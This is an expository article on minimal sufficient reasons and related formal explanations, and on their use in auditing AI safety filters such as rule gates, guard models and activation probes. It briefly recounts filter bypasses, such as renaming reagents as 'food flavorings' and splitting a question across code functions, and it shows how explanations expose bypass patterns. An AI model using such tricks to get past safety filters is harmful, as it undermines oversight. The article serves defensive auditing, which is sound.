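# Abductive and prime-implicant explanations for auditing safety filters

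## What is a minimal sufficient reason, and what could it tell an auditor?

An abductive explanation of a classifier's decision on one input is a minimal set of input features whose values guarantee that decision, whatever values the other features take. Researchers also call it a prime-implicant explanation or a minimal sufficient reason. The idea comes from formal explainable AI, which uses logic and automated proof to explain what machine-learning models do.

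One possible use of these explanations is auditing safety filters, the classifiers that AI companies put around their models to flag harmful or forbidden texts and actions. Flagging too much interferes with legitimate work, and flagging too little lets dangerous requests through. Explanations that come with a proof would help anyone who has to check a filter, though how easy it is to get the proof depends a good deal on the kind of filter.

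### Four kinds of safety filter

The simplest kind of safety filter is a list of rules. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Procedure without Judgment*, describe one called GlassGate, which screens an AI agent's requests to use tools. GlassGate receives each request as ten fields, including the tool, the target domain, the caller's authorization level and flags for personal, credential and financial data. It checks eight blocking rules in order, blocks the request at the first match, and allows it if none match. One rule blocks any request that would send credentials to a public or unknown domain through an outbound channel such as email. GlassGate is a research policy that the team kept fixed throughout its experiments.

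Free text is too varied for rules like these, so developers train small language models on labelled examples to sort texts into categories. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 is one such classifier, fine-tuned to detect attempts to subvert a model's instructions. It comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *BELLS-O* (2026) includes both versions in its comparison of supervision systems for language models.

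A guard model is a safety filter built from a language model, usually one fine-tuned to give verdicts. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) divides the task into prompt moderation (is the user's request unsafe?) and response moderation (is the answer unsafe, given the request?). In both cases the model estimates p(y | x), the probability of a verdict y, "safe" or "unsafe", given a text x. Meta's Llama Guard series, according to *TRACE* (2026), returns the verdict as text and judges by a predefined list of risk categories. The current version, Llama Guard 4, has 12 billion parameters. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) mentions two other guard models, both from the autumn of 2025. Qwen3Guard Stream checks a reply token by token as it is generated, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads the operator's policy and reasons about whether the text breaks it.

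Running a second language model on every request takes a lot of compute. An activation probe avoids most of that compute by reusing the main model's internal activations, the long vectors that the model computes for each token. The probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes these activations as input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic formula. The probe multiplies each token's activation vector x_j by a learned weight vector w, averages the results over all n tokens, adds a constant b, squashes the total into a number between 0 and 1, and flags the text if that number exceeds a threshold τ. Google has deployed probes that grew out of this work in its public Gemini models.

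Companies also combine different kinds of filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, built at Anthropic. A linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe with a fine-tuned guard model. On real traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for its predecessor.

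The features depend on the kind of filter. For a rule-based gate, they are the fields of the request. For a text classifier or a guard model, they are words or tokens. A probe is an awkward case because its inputs are activations, which mean nothing to a human reader. Its formula is simple, but the activations are computed from the words by the entire language model.

### Two questions that error rates leave open

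Developers already measure how often their filters go wrong. Kramár and colleagues, for example, report how often their probes flag harmless prompts (the false positive rate) and how often they miss attacks (the false negative rate). An auditor who has both rates still has two unanswered questions.

A spurious trigger is a word or pattern that makes a filter flag an input but does not make the input harmful. Kramár and colleagues work on cyber-attacks, where malicious requests closely resemble requests from people defending their own systems. A filter trained on such data can easily learn to depend on vocabulary that attackers and defenders share. If the test set contains few harmless uses of that vocabulary, the false positive rate will look fine even though the filter flags inputs for the wrong reasons.

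A bypass pattern is a word or pattern whose presence makes a filter pass inputs that it should flag. Attackers got past an earlier Anthropic filter by having the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", and by splitting a forbidden question across several functions in a code file. Cunningham and colleagues learned of such tricks from human testers, who spent more than 1,700 hours on the newer system alone, but testers find only the bypass patterns they think of.

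### Definitions, on a filter that reads four words

Take a filter that looks only at whether four words are present in a text. It computes

score = −2 + 3(bomb) + 2(make) + 1(how) − 2(game),

where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and it flags the text when the score exceeds 0. A text that contains "bomb", "make" and "how" but not "game" scores 4, so the filter flags it. Why?

This section uses a slightly simplified version of the definitions in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026), which follow the notation now usual in the field. F is the set of features, v is the input in question, κ is the classifier and c = κ(v) is its decision.

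A **sufficient reason** is a set S of features whose values force the decision: κ(x) = c for every input x that has x_i = v_i for all i in S. The phrase "every input" needs a range. The values that the left-out features may take form the replacement set, and for the four-word filter it is simply every combination of present and absent. (For real text the choice is much harder.)

A **minimal sufficient reason** is a sufficient set of features S with no proper subset that is also sufficient. A sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added, so to check that S is minimal, we only need to try removing its features one at a time.

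A **smallest sufficient reason** is a sufficient reason with the fewest features. *ExplAIner* (2026), which presents a query language for explanations, distinguishes it from a minimal sufficient reason, which contains no smaller sufficient reason. Every smallest reason is minimal, but a minimal reason can have more features than a smallest one.

The flagged text has exactly three minimal sufficient reasons. An auditor can check that one is sufficient by keeping its conditions fixed and choosing the values of the remaining words that lower the score most. Among the remaining words, "bomb", "make" and "how" are set to absent and "game" to present. If the score still exceeds 0, no other combination can bring it to 0 or below.

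| Conditions kept | Lowest possible score | Lowest score after dropping one condition |
|---|---|---|
| "bomb" present, "game" absent | −2 + 3 = 1 | without "bomb": −2; without "no game": −1 |
| "bomb" present, "make" present | −2 + 3 + 2 − 2 = 1 | without "bomb": −2; without "make": −1 |
| "make" present, "how" present, "game" absent | −2 + 2 + 1 = 1 | without "make": −1; without "how": 0; without "no game": −1 |

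Every number in the last column is 0 or less, so no condition can be dropped. The pair "bomb" and "how" is not a sufficient reason, because when "make" is absent and "game" is present, the score is exactly 0 and the filter passes the text. The three reasons are {bomb, no game}, {bomb, make} and {make, how, no game}. All three are minimal, but only the two pairs are smallest sufficient reasons.

Two of the three reasons include the absence of a word. The filter subtracts points for "game", so "bomb" alone doesn't guarantee a flag when "game" might also appear. An auditor who tested the filter only by deleting words would miss this. They would find that the text is still flagged for "bomb" after "make" and "how" are deleted, and could easily conclude that "bomb" is the whole reason.

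A **contrastive explanation** identifies what would have to change for the classification to differ. It is a minimal set T of features such that some input x agrees with v on every feature outside T but κ(x) ≠ c. No single change unflags the text, because its score never falls below 1. Changing both features in any of four pairs does: {bomb, make}, {bomb, how}, {bomb, game} and {make, game}, where changing "game" means adding it. One example is enough to establish such a set, whereas a sufficient reason is a claim about all inputs.

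*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) shows that each minimal sufficient reason is a minimal "hitting set" of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. A hitting set shares at least one feature with every explanation of the other kind, and it is minimal if no smaller subset of it does. A complete list of one kind of explanation therefore yields a complete list of the other. In the four-word filter, {bomb, make} shares a word with each of the four pairs, but neither "bomb" nor "make" alone is in all four.

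### Rules of the filter and reasons for one text

The term "prime implicant" comes from the theory of Boolean functions. An implicant of a decision is a combination of feature values that guarantees the decision, and a prime implicant is one that would lose this guarantee if any of its feature values were removed. This definition does not refer to a particular input. In *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, Liu and Lorini (2021) describe being a prime implicant as a global property of the classifier, and an abductive explanation as local because it must also be true of the input being explained.

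The four-word filter has three prime implicants for flagging, which are the three combinations in the table. The text with "bomb", "make" and "how" satisfies all three, so each is an explanation of its verdict. A text with "bomb", "make" and "game" scores 1 and satisfies only {bomb, make}, so that is its only explanation. Passing has four prime implicants: {no bomb, no make}, {no bomb, no how}, {no bomb, game} and {no make, game}.

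A sufficient reason matters a good deal to an auditor because, although it is found by studying one text, it is also a rule that the filter applies to every text that fits it. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) state this as a small theorem in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*: two decisions that share a sufficient reason must have the same outcome.

### What the reasons reveal about the four-word filter

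The third reason, {make, how, no game}, guarantees that the filter flags every text that contains "make" and "how" but not "game". "How do I make bread?" scores 1 and gets flagged. The auditor has found this spurious trigger by examining a text about bombs that the filter was right to flag. Counting errors on harmful texts could not have revealed it, because the filter made no errors on those texts.

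Contrastive explanations help the auditor find what gets through. The explanation {make, game} means that removing "make" and adding "game" flips the verdict. The changed text, which has "bomb", "how" and "game", might read "How does one build a bomb? It's for a game", and it scores 0. Its minimal sufficient reason is {game, no make}. This proves that any text with "game" and without "make" passes, whether or not it mentions a bomb, so the auditor has a bypass pattern. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the step from a contrastive explanation to a reason for the changed input works in general.

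Liu and Lorini formalize the worry about wrong reasons, using discrimination as their example. A bank's classifier accepts applicants who are employed and are either male or property owners. Alice has a job but is neither male nor an owner, so the classifier rejects her. The minimal sufficient reason for the rejection is {not male, not owner}. Changing her sex alone would reverse the decision, so {not male} is a contrastive explanation. Liu and Lorini call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as sex, could alter it, and they prove that a decision is biased exactly when some contrastive explanation contains only protected features. An auditor of a safety filter could treat words with no bearing on harm as the protected features. The four-word filter does badly on this test because its verdict on a text about bombs depends on "make" and "game".

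A minimal sufficient reason is a fact about the filter, so a person still has to judge whether a word has any bearing on harm. For example, deciding whether {bomb, make} is a good reason to flag a text requires knowledge of bombs and of the other things people make.

### Where the idea comes from

Logicians and circuit designers used prime implicants long before anyone applied them to machine learning. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, used them to explain single decisions of trained classifiers and called the results "PI-explanations". They converted probabilistic classifiers into decision diagrams that give the same answer on every input, and read the explanations off the diagrams. Their running example is a university that admits students based on four yes-or-no features: work experience, being a first-time applicant, passing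 the entrance exam and having good grades. For a student with all four, any one of three reasons is enough for admission. One reason consists of two features, and the other two consist of three each. A first-time applicant who has work experience but failed the exam and has poor grades is rejected for a single reason, which combines the failed exam and the poor grades.

The method depended on the conversion, which can produce enormous diagrams and which Shih and colleagues had worked out only for certain Bayesian networks. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) dropped that requirement in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. Their approach works for any model that can be written as a set of constraints, as long as a solver can determine whether given feature values entail a given prediction. They demonstrated it on neural networks. Abduction is reasoning from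 an observation back to hypotheses that would account for it. Here the observation is the prediction, the background theory is the model and the hypotheses are the feature values.

Darwiche and Hirth then introduced the name "sufficient reason" and built a wider theory around it. They defined the complete reason for a decision as all its sufficient reasons joined by "or", and a necessary feature as one that appears in every sufficient reason. When the features are binary, changing only a necessary feature always flips the decision. The text about bombs has no necessary feature, which also explains why no single change gets it past the filter.

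The terminology is not fully settled. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) treats sufficient reasons, PI-explanations and abductive explanations as the same thing, and Darwiche and Hirth define a sufficient reason as minimal. Others use the term "weak" abductive explanation for a set of features that forces the decision but may include unnecessary ones. Arunkumar and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by writing "minimal sufficient reason" in full.

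### How reasons differ from importance scores

Most people who explain a classifier today use a tool that gives each feature a number. LIME samples inputs close to the one in question and fits a simple model to the classifier's answers on them. SHAP uses a formula from game theory that treats features as players. The value of a set of features is the expected output when those features keep their values and the rest vary, and a feature's score is the average amount it adds to that value as it joins the others. Suppose that each of the four words appears in half of all texts, independently of the rest. SHAP then divides the flagged text's score of 4 into 1.5 for "bomb", 1 for "make", 1 for the absence of "game" and 0.5 for "how". These numbers rank the words, and one could still calculate the reasons from them if the filter only adds up weights. That no longer works when words interact, as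 they do in any neural filter. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives small models in which SHAP assigns zero to the only feature that forces the output. A minimal sufficient reason does not rank features, but it guarantees that the ones it contains force the output, and anyone can refute that guarantee by producing a single counterexample.

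### How many reasons, and how long

Three reasons of two or three conditions each are easy to read, and GlassGate shows that the reasons for a realistic rule-based gate's decisions can be nearly as simple. Arunkumar and colleagues computed every minimal sufficient reason for the gate's decisions on all 124,416 possible requests. Each reason for a block contains two or three of the ten fields. Blocked requests also have, on average, between three and four details that look suspicious because they match part of a blocking rule but belong to no minimal sufficient reason. An audit log that listed everything suspicious would make the relevant details hard to find. But 52% of requests have more than one minimal sufficient reason, so a log entry that gives only one may be correct and still omit another rule that would have blocked the same request.

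Even small learned classifiers can have many long explanations. Shih and colleagues trained one to guess the party of members of the US Congress from 16 votes. For one Republican, they found 30 separate explanations, the shortest of which needed 9 of the 16 votes. Across all its possible decisions, the classifier has 506 explanations, each using 9 to 13 votes. A chatbot prompt may have hundreds of tokens, each with thousands of possible replacements. A reason that includes more than half of those tokens would be of little use to an auditor, even with a sound proof.

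In GlassGate, passes also need longer explanations than blocks. A request is blocked if it matches any one rule, but to pass it must match none of the eight, and the minimal reasons for a pass contain three to six fields. An auditor studying what a gate lets through should expect the longer explanations.

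## How are these explanations computed, and how hard is it?

Four words have only 16 subsets, so anyone can find the reasons for the four-word filter by hand. Thirty words have more than a billion subsets, so a program that tested each one would be too slow to use even on a short prompt. Practical methods test far fewer by relying on the fact that a sufficient reason stays sufficient when features are added to it.

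### Freeing one feature at a time

The most common method is the deletion algorithm. It starts with the whole input, which is trivially a sufficient reason for the filter's verdict, and removes parts as long as what remains is still a sufficient reason.

1. Hold every feature fixed at its value in the input.
2. Free one feature, so that it may take any value in the replacement set.
3. Run a sufficiency check on the features that are still fixed. If they force the verdict, leave the new feature free for good. If they don't, fix it again and keep it for good.
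4. Go back to step 2 with the next feature, until every feature has had one turn.

The features still fixed at the end form a minimal sufficient reason. Ignatiev and colleagues applied this procedure to machine-learning models in 2018, but it is much older. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), Marques-Silva traces it to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant and mentions that some authors find it implicit in nineteenth-century work.

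The algorithm checks each feature once, so n features need n checks. A feature that it keeps never needs a second check, because it would fail again. Suppose the algorithm keeps "make" because freeing it would let some text through. The algorithm only frees more features after that, so the same text still agrees with every other feature that is still fixed, and freeing "make" would still let it through. At the end, none of the remaining features can be removed, so the explanation is minimal by definition.

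The four-word filter computes −2 + 3(bomb) + 2(make) + 1(how) − 2(game) and flags a text if the result exceeds 0. The text in question contains "bomb", "make" and "how" but not "game". Here is the algorithm on that text, with the features in two different orders:

| Feature freed | Features still fixed | Lowest possible score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Order: how, make, game, bomb** | | | |
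| how | bomb, make, no game | 3 | leave free |
| make | bomb, no game | 1 | leave free |
| game | bomb | −1 | keep |
| bomb | no game | −2 | keep |
| **Order: bomb, make, how, game** | | | |
| bomb | make, how, no game | 1 | leave free |
| make | how, no game | −1 | keep |
| how | make, no game | 0 | keep |
| game | make, how | −1 | keep |

The upper run returns {bomb, no game} and the lower run returns {make, how, no game}. Both are minimal, but the lower one has three features even though a two-feature explanation exists. Of the 24 possible orders, nine lead to {bomb, no game}, nine to {bomb, make}, and the six that begin with "bomb" lead to {make, how, no game}.

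The gap can be much wider. A filter might flag every text that contains the word "bomb" and every text that contains all of ten other words. Given a text with all eleven words, the algorithm returns a ten-word reason if it frees "bomb" first, even though "bomb" alone is a sufficient reason.

In *Towards Formal XAI*, Bassan and Katz (2022) try to avoid long reasons by freeing the least important features first, since those are the most likely to be unnecessary. They estimate each feature's importance with a quick heuristic. An auditor might prefer to free the most important features first. Freeing "bomb" first shows whether the filter would have flagged the text without it, and if so, the algorithm returns a reason that doesn't include "bomb". The algorithm will return any given minimal sufficient reason if it first frees all the features outside that reason.

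### Why counterexamples and reasons determine each other

A failed sufficiency check produces a counterexample, an input that agrees with the fixed features but gets the other verdict. The deletion algorithm discards these counterexamples, but other algorithms keep them and use the duality from the previous section, in which the minimal sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations.

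*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* derives this from a 1987 theorem about diagnosing faulty systems, but there is also a short direct proof. Suppose a set S shares no feature with some contrastive explanation T. By definition, changing only the features in T can flip the verdict. The changed input still agrees with the original on S, so S doesn't force the verdict. Conversely, if S doesn't force the verdict, some input agrees with the original on S but gets a different verdict. The features on which the two inputs differ all lie outside S and include a contrastive explanation, so S shares no feature with that explanation. A set is therefore sufficient exactly when it shares a feature with every contrastive explanation, and the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations.

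We can check this on the four-word filter, whose contrastive explanations are {bomb, how}, {bomb, make}, {bomb, game} and {make, game}, where "game" stands for the word's absence from the text. A set that includes "bomb" hits the first three and needs either "make" or "game" to hit the last, which gives {bomb, make} and {bomb, game}. A set without "bomb" needs "how", "make" and "game" to hit the first three, and {how, make, game} also hits the last. These are the only possibilities, and they match the three reasons in the previous section's table.

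Marques-Silva notes that a feature occurs in some minimal sufficient reason if and only if it occurs in some contrastive explanation. An auditor who suspects a particular word can therefore rule it out as part of any minimal reason for the verdict if no minimal change that flips the verdict involves it.

### Finding a smallest reason, and then all of them

To find a smallest sufficient reason, Ignatiev and colleagues use an algorithm that keeps a list of feature sets whose changes have flipped the verdict. In each round, it computes a smallest set that contains at least one feature from every entry on the list, then checks whether that set is sufficient. If the check fails, the algorithm takes the features that changed in the counterexample, adds them to the list as a new entry, and tries again. If the check succeeds, the set is a smallest sufficient reason, because any sufficient reason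 must contain a feature from every entry and no smaller set does.

With a small addition, the same procedure finds all the reasons. It records each reason it finds and then skips any set that contains that reason. The table shows one possible run on the four-word filter.

| Check | Features held fixed | Words in a text that passes | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | make | bomb, how |
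| 2 | bomb | bomb, how, game | make, game |
| 3 | make, how | make, how, game | bomb, game |
| 4 | bomb, make | none exists | |
| 5 | bomb, no game | none exists | |
| 6 | how, no game | how | bomb, make |
| 7 | make, how, no game | none exists | |

Check 4 finds a smallest reason, so an auditor who wanted only that could stop there. After check 7, every set that hits all four pairs contains a reason already found, so the search ends. It has found all three reasons and, as a by-product, all four contrastive explanations. In this run, each counterexample happened to change as few features as possible. In general, the program needs further checks to shrink a counterexample to a contrastive explanation.

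Computing a smallest hitting set is a hard problem, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern optimization solvers can do it in practice, and that this approach is often faster than searching directly for the smallest reason. The bigger risk is that the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of features in the worst case, whereas the deletion algorithm never needs more than n checks.

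*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* reports how much computation it took to find these explanations in experiments. One experiment used a spam filter made of boosted trees, which are small decision trees whose scores are added up. For each of 2,344 emails, the program listed every minimal sufficient reason and every contrastive explanation. An average email had about 8 reasons and 11 contrastive explanations, and finding them all took 75 calls to a solver and 2.9 seconds. The slowest email took 23 seconds. A classifier of credit risks needed ten times as many calls on average, and more than 7,800 in one case. Sorting spam is close to the job of a simple text filter, but the researchers had reduced each email to the ten most influential words because the method couldn't handle more, and real prompts are much longer.

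### What answers a sufficiency check

The main work in all of these algorithms is the sufficiency check. For the four-word filter, the check takes one line of arithmetic. For other classifiers, a solver is usually used to search for a counterexample under three kinds of constraint: the fixed features keep their original values, the verdict is the one the classifier computes for the input, and that verdict differs from the original. If the solver shows that no input satisfies all of them, it has proved that the fixed features are sufficient over the whole replacement set.

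The right solver depends on the classifier. For a list of rules, it is enough to use a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can be true. A rule-based gate like GlassGate is simple to translate into such a formula. A counterexample for a blocked request is a request that matches none of the blocking rules, and for a request that passes, it is one that matches at least one of them. If a list mixes rules for both verdicts, the formula also has to respect their order, because a rule changes the verdict only if no earlier rule with the original verdict matches.

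Boosted trees add up numerical scores, so the spam experiment used an SMT solver, which handles arithmetic as well as logic. Neural networks also need a solver that can do arithmetic. Most of the results below concern ReLU networks, in which each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. Ignatiev and colleagues translated such networks into mixed-integer programs, which are systems of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. The translation writes each neuron's weighted sum as t − s, where neither t nor s is negative, and adds a yes-or-no variable that forces one of the two to be 0, so that t equals the neuron's output.

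Every neuron whose sum could be either positive or negative adds one of these yes-or-no variables, and in the worst case the solver must consider every combination of them, which is about a quadrillion for fifty neurons. Verifiers designed for neural networks use specialized methods to solve the same problem. Bassan and Katz use one for their sufficiency checks and observe that the checks slow down as the deletion algorithm proceeds, because each freed feature enlarges the space the verifier must search. Checks for contrastive explanations with a single feature are much quicker, since all the other features stay fixed.

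If the solver runs out of time on a check, the deletion algorithm can treat the check as failed and keep the feature. The set it returns is still a proven sufficient reason, though it may not be minimal.

### Converting the classifier first

An auditor who wants to explain thousands of decisions by the same filter may prefer to do the hard work once, as Shih and colleagues did when they converted Bayesian networks into decision diagrams. de Colnet and Marquis (2023), in *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits*, study a more general target for the conversion, the decision-DNNF circuit. Its internal nodes are either decision nodes, which branch on the value of one feature, or "and" nodes, which join parts of the circuit that have no features in common.

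This structure makes the sufficiency check fast. A program works through the circuit from the bottom up to find out whether a set of fixed features forces a flag. At a decision node on a fixed feature, it looks only at the branch for that feature's value. At a decision node on a free feature, both branches must force a flag. At an "and" node, every part must force a flag, and the program can check each part separately because the parts share no features. It visits each node once, so the time is proportional to the size of the circuit.

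De Colnet and Marquis give an algorithm that uses such a circuit to list any number k of the whole classifier's prime implicants, which are its rules for all inputs, in time polynomial in k and the size of the circuit. Surprisingly, listing all the reasons for one particular input seems to be harder. They show that an algorithm that did this in time polynomial in the sizes of its input and output, even for decision trees, would answer a long-standing question about listing minimal hitting sets, which was still open when they wrote.

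However, the complete set of rules may be too long to be useful. The number of prime implicants of a function of n yes-or-no features can grow in proportion to 3ⁿ/n, which eventually exceeds the 2ⁿ possible inputs. The circuit can also be exponentially large, and Marques-Silva reports that this worst case is common.

### How the difficulty depends on the classifier

Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by how the effort of solving them grows with the size of the input, so we can compare these problems without reference to any particular program or computer. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) applies it to classifiers with yes-or-no features. The relevant results involve four classes.

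- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. These count as tractable.
- NP contains the problems for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Can this filter's verdict change if we free these words?" is an example, because a counterexample proves the answer.
- coNP contains the problems for which a "no" has such a proof. The sufficiency check belongs here: a counterexample shows that a set isn't sufficient, but there may be no short proof that it is.
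- Σ₂ᴾ (pronounced "sigma-two-P") contains problems with one search inside another. "Is there a set of at most ten words that forces the verdict for every choice of the others?" has this form. It would be in NP if each sufficiency check were free.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for any NP-complete problem, and that Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are harder still.

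| Problem | Linear classifier | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a given set is sufficient | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Find a smallest sufficient reason | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Find the fewest changes that flip the verdict | P | P | NP-complete |

For linear classifiers, every task in the table is easy, and even a smallest reason can be found quickly by ranking the features. For decision trees, only finding a smallest reason is hard. The deletion algorithm still runs in polynomial time because it makes n easy checks.

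This follows from the structure of a decision tree, in which each path is a series of tests that ends in a verdict. To explain why a text was flagged, we take every path that ends in "pass" and list the features on which the text departs from it. A set of the text's features forces the flag exactly when it includes at least one feature from each list, because no text with those features can then follow a "pass" path. Once we discard any list that contains another, the remaining lists are the contrastive explanations. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that this yields all of them in polynomial time. Finding a minimal set that includes a feature from every list is also easy, but finding a smallest one is a classic NP-hard problem.

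Marques-Silva uses this method on a tree that classifies tic-tac-toe positions. The position he studies follows a path with five tests, so a person reading the tree would probably give all five as the reason. There are three paths to the other verdict, and the features that block them are {3}, {5} and {2, 5}. A sufficient reason must include a feature from each set, so the only minimal one is {3, 5}. The other three tests on the path are irrelevant, and in other trees the number of irrelevant tests can be arbitrarily large. An auditor shouldn't assume that a filter's rules show which features were needed for a verdict just because they are readable.

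### Why a vote of simple trees is hard to explain

A random forest decides by majority vote among many decision trees. Marques-Silva proves that the forest is hard to analyze even though each tree is easy. The proof starts with a logical puzzle whose n conditions must all hold at once. Each condition gets a small tree that votes "flag" if the condition holds and "pass" otherwise, and another n − 1 trees always vote "pass". The forest flags an input only if all n condition trees vote "flag", because otherwise "pass" has the majority. Finding out whether the forest ever flags anything is therefore equivalent to finding out whether the puzzle has a solution, which is Boolean satisfiability, the original NP-complete problem.

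If the forest never flags anything, the empty set is a sufficient reason for passing, so even the simplest sufficiency check, with nothing held fixed, is coNP-complete for forests. Deciding whether a given set is a minimal sufficient reason requires checking that the set is sufficient and that freeing any single feature allows a counterexample. This problem is complete for Dᴾ, the class of problems that pair a coNP question with an NP question.

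Barceló and colleagues use a similar construction to show that a ReLU network can compute any logical formula, so questions about networks are at least as hard as questions about formulas. A small, fixed number of layers is enough, so the questions can be just as hard for a shallow filter.

An auditor might only want to know whether a suspect word occurs in any minimal reason for a verdict. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) shows that this takes polynomial time for decision trees. The problem is in NP for any classifier where it is easy to check whether a set of features is sufficient for the verdict, and in Σ₂ᴾ for forests, boosted trees and neural networks.

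Explaining a filter that monitors an agent through a whole session is harder still. *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (2026) proves that verifying a sufficient reason for the behavior of a system that responds to a continuing sequence of events is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all the classes above.

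### Does a weaker guarantee make the problem easier?

Sufficient reasons can be very long because they must hold for all possible values of the other features, including absurd ones. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that this rigidity is often criticized. An obvious response is to require only that the chosen features determine the verdict with high probability.

*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) studies this version for classifiers written as logical circuits. A set of features S is δ-relevant if the verdict stays the same with probability at least δ when the features in S keep their values and all others are set at random. When "bomb" is present, the four-word filter flags six of the eight combinations of the other words, so {bomb} is δ-relevant for δ = 0.75 even though it isn't a sufficient reason.

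Deciding whether a small δ-relevant set exists is complete for the complexity class NP^PP, so this problem also has no known efficient algorithm. The NP part is the search through possible sets. The PP part is checking, for each set, whether a large enough share of the replacements preserves the verdict, and there may be exponentially many replacements to count.

Sampling a few thousand random replacements gives a good estimate of the probability without exact counting. The estimate is misleading only when the true value is very close to δ, so Wäldchen and colleagues consider a relaxed problem in which the algorithm only has to distinguish sets that reach δ from sets that fall short by some margin. Finding a smallest set is still hard, even approximately. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, where d is the number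 of features and α is any positive number. Returning the entire input already guarantees a factor of d, so this result rules out guarantees much better than that trivial one.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) extends these results to ReLU networks with any discrete or continuous inputs, and also proposes training networks to give their own reasons. It distinguishes three kinds of sufficiency by how the left-out features are replaced. A baseline reason preserves the verdict when one fixed set of values replaces them, such as the "mask" token that some language models use for a missing word. A robust reason preserves it for every replacement within some distance of the original, and a probabilistic reason preserves it with high probability for random replacements.

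| Kind of sufficiency | Finding a smallest reason | Approximating its size, for any ε > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | NP-complete | NP-hard within a factor of n^(1−ε) |
| Robust | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-hard within a factor of n^(1/2−ε) |
| Probabilistic | NP^PP-hard | NP-hard within a factor of n^(1−ε) |

In the baseline row, checking a reason takes a single run of the network, but finding the smallest reason is still intractable in the worst case. A weaker guarantee makes each check faster, but the number of sets to choose from is still enormous.

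### What worst-case hardness means in practice

These theorems describe how computational effort grows in the worst case. The proofs use classifiers built to encode hard logic problems, and a filter trained on real prompts may be very different. Bassan and colleagues note that their limits don't directly apply to the running times of heuristic methods, and Barceló and colleagues list their worst-case focus as a limitation.

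Despite the Dᴾ-completeness result for random forests, Marques-Silva reports that solvers can explain forests with thousands of nodes, a size he considered typical of practical applications in 2022. Rule lists are also hard to explain in theory, but he describes computing their explanations as very efficient in practice.

Most of the hardness results also concern smallest reasons, which an auditor can often do without. A minimal reason is already proven sufficient and contains no superfluous features, and an auditor can bound how much longer it is than the smallest. Bassan and Katz do this by searching for contrastive explanations with one or two features while the deletion algorithm runs. Every sufficient reason must include each of the single features and at least one feature from each pair, which gives a lower bound on its length. If the algorithm finds a reason with 7 features and the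 lower bound is 5, the reason is at most 1.4 times as long as the smallest. In the four-word filter, no single feature appears in all four pairs, so the bound is 2. This proves that {bomb, make} is as short as possible and that {make, how, no game} is at most 1.5 times as long as the smallest reason. The method is consistent with the theorems on approximation, because nobody can guarantee in advance that the lower bound will be close to the length of the reason found.

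Finding even one minimal reason for a guard model's decision requires one sufficiency check per token, so a 400-token prompt needs 400 checks, each a coNP-complete problem on a large network. In 2022, Marques-Silva put the limit for exact explanations of neural networks at a few tens of neurons, and expected it to rise only as fast as solvers for such networks improve.

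## What may the left-out words be replaced with?

A sufficient reason is a set of words that guarantees the filter's verdict whatever the other words are, so an auditor has to decide which other words are allowed before testing for one. For real text, the auditor can choose among several sets of replacements, and the same words may be a sufficient reason under one set but not another.

Shrinking the replacement set removes possible counterexamples, so every sufficient set of features stays sufficient and some features may become unnecessary. The reasons can therefore get shorter, but their guarantee covers fewer replacements.

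Take the four-word filter, which flags a text if −2 + 3(bomb) + 2(make) + 1(how) − 2(game) exceeds 0. Here are the minimal reasons for flagging the text with "bomb", "make" and "how", under four different assumptions about the left-out words:

| What may happen to the left-out words | Minimal sufficient reasons |
|---|---|
| Each may be present or absent | {bomb, make}, {bomb, no game}, {make, how, no game} |
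| The same, but no text contains both "bomb" and "game" | {bomb}, {make, how, no game} |
| All of them are absent | {bomb}, {make, how} |
| Each is present with probability ½, and the verdict must stay the same at least 75% of the time | {bomb}, {make, how}, {make, no game}, {how, no game} |

In the last three rows, "bomb" alone is a sufficient reason, yet the filter passes "How does one build a bomb? It's for a game", which scores 0. The second row excludes this text, the third does not test it, and the fourth counts it among the 25% of exceptions. An auditor who saw only the reason {bomb}, without the replacement set, could easily conclude that the filter flags every text about bombs.

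### Any token in any position

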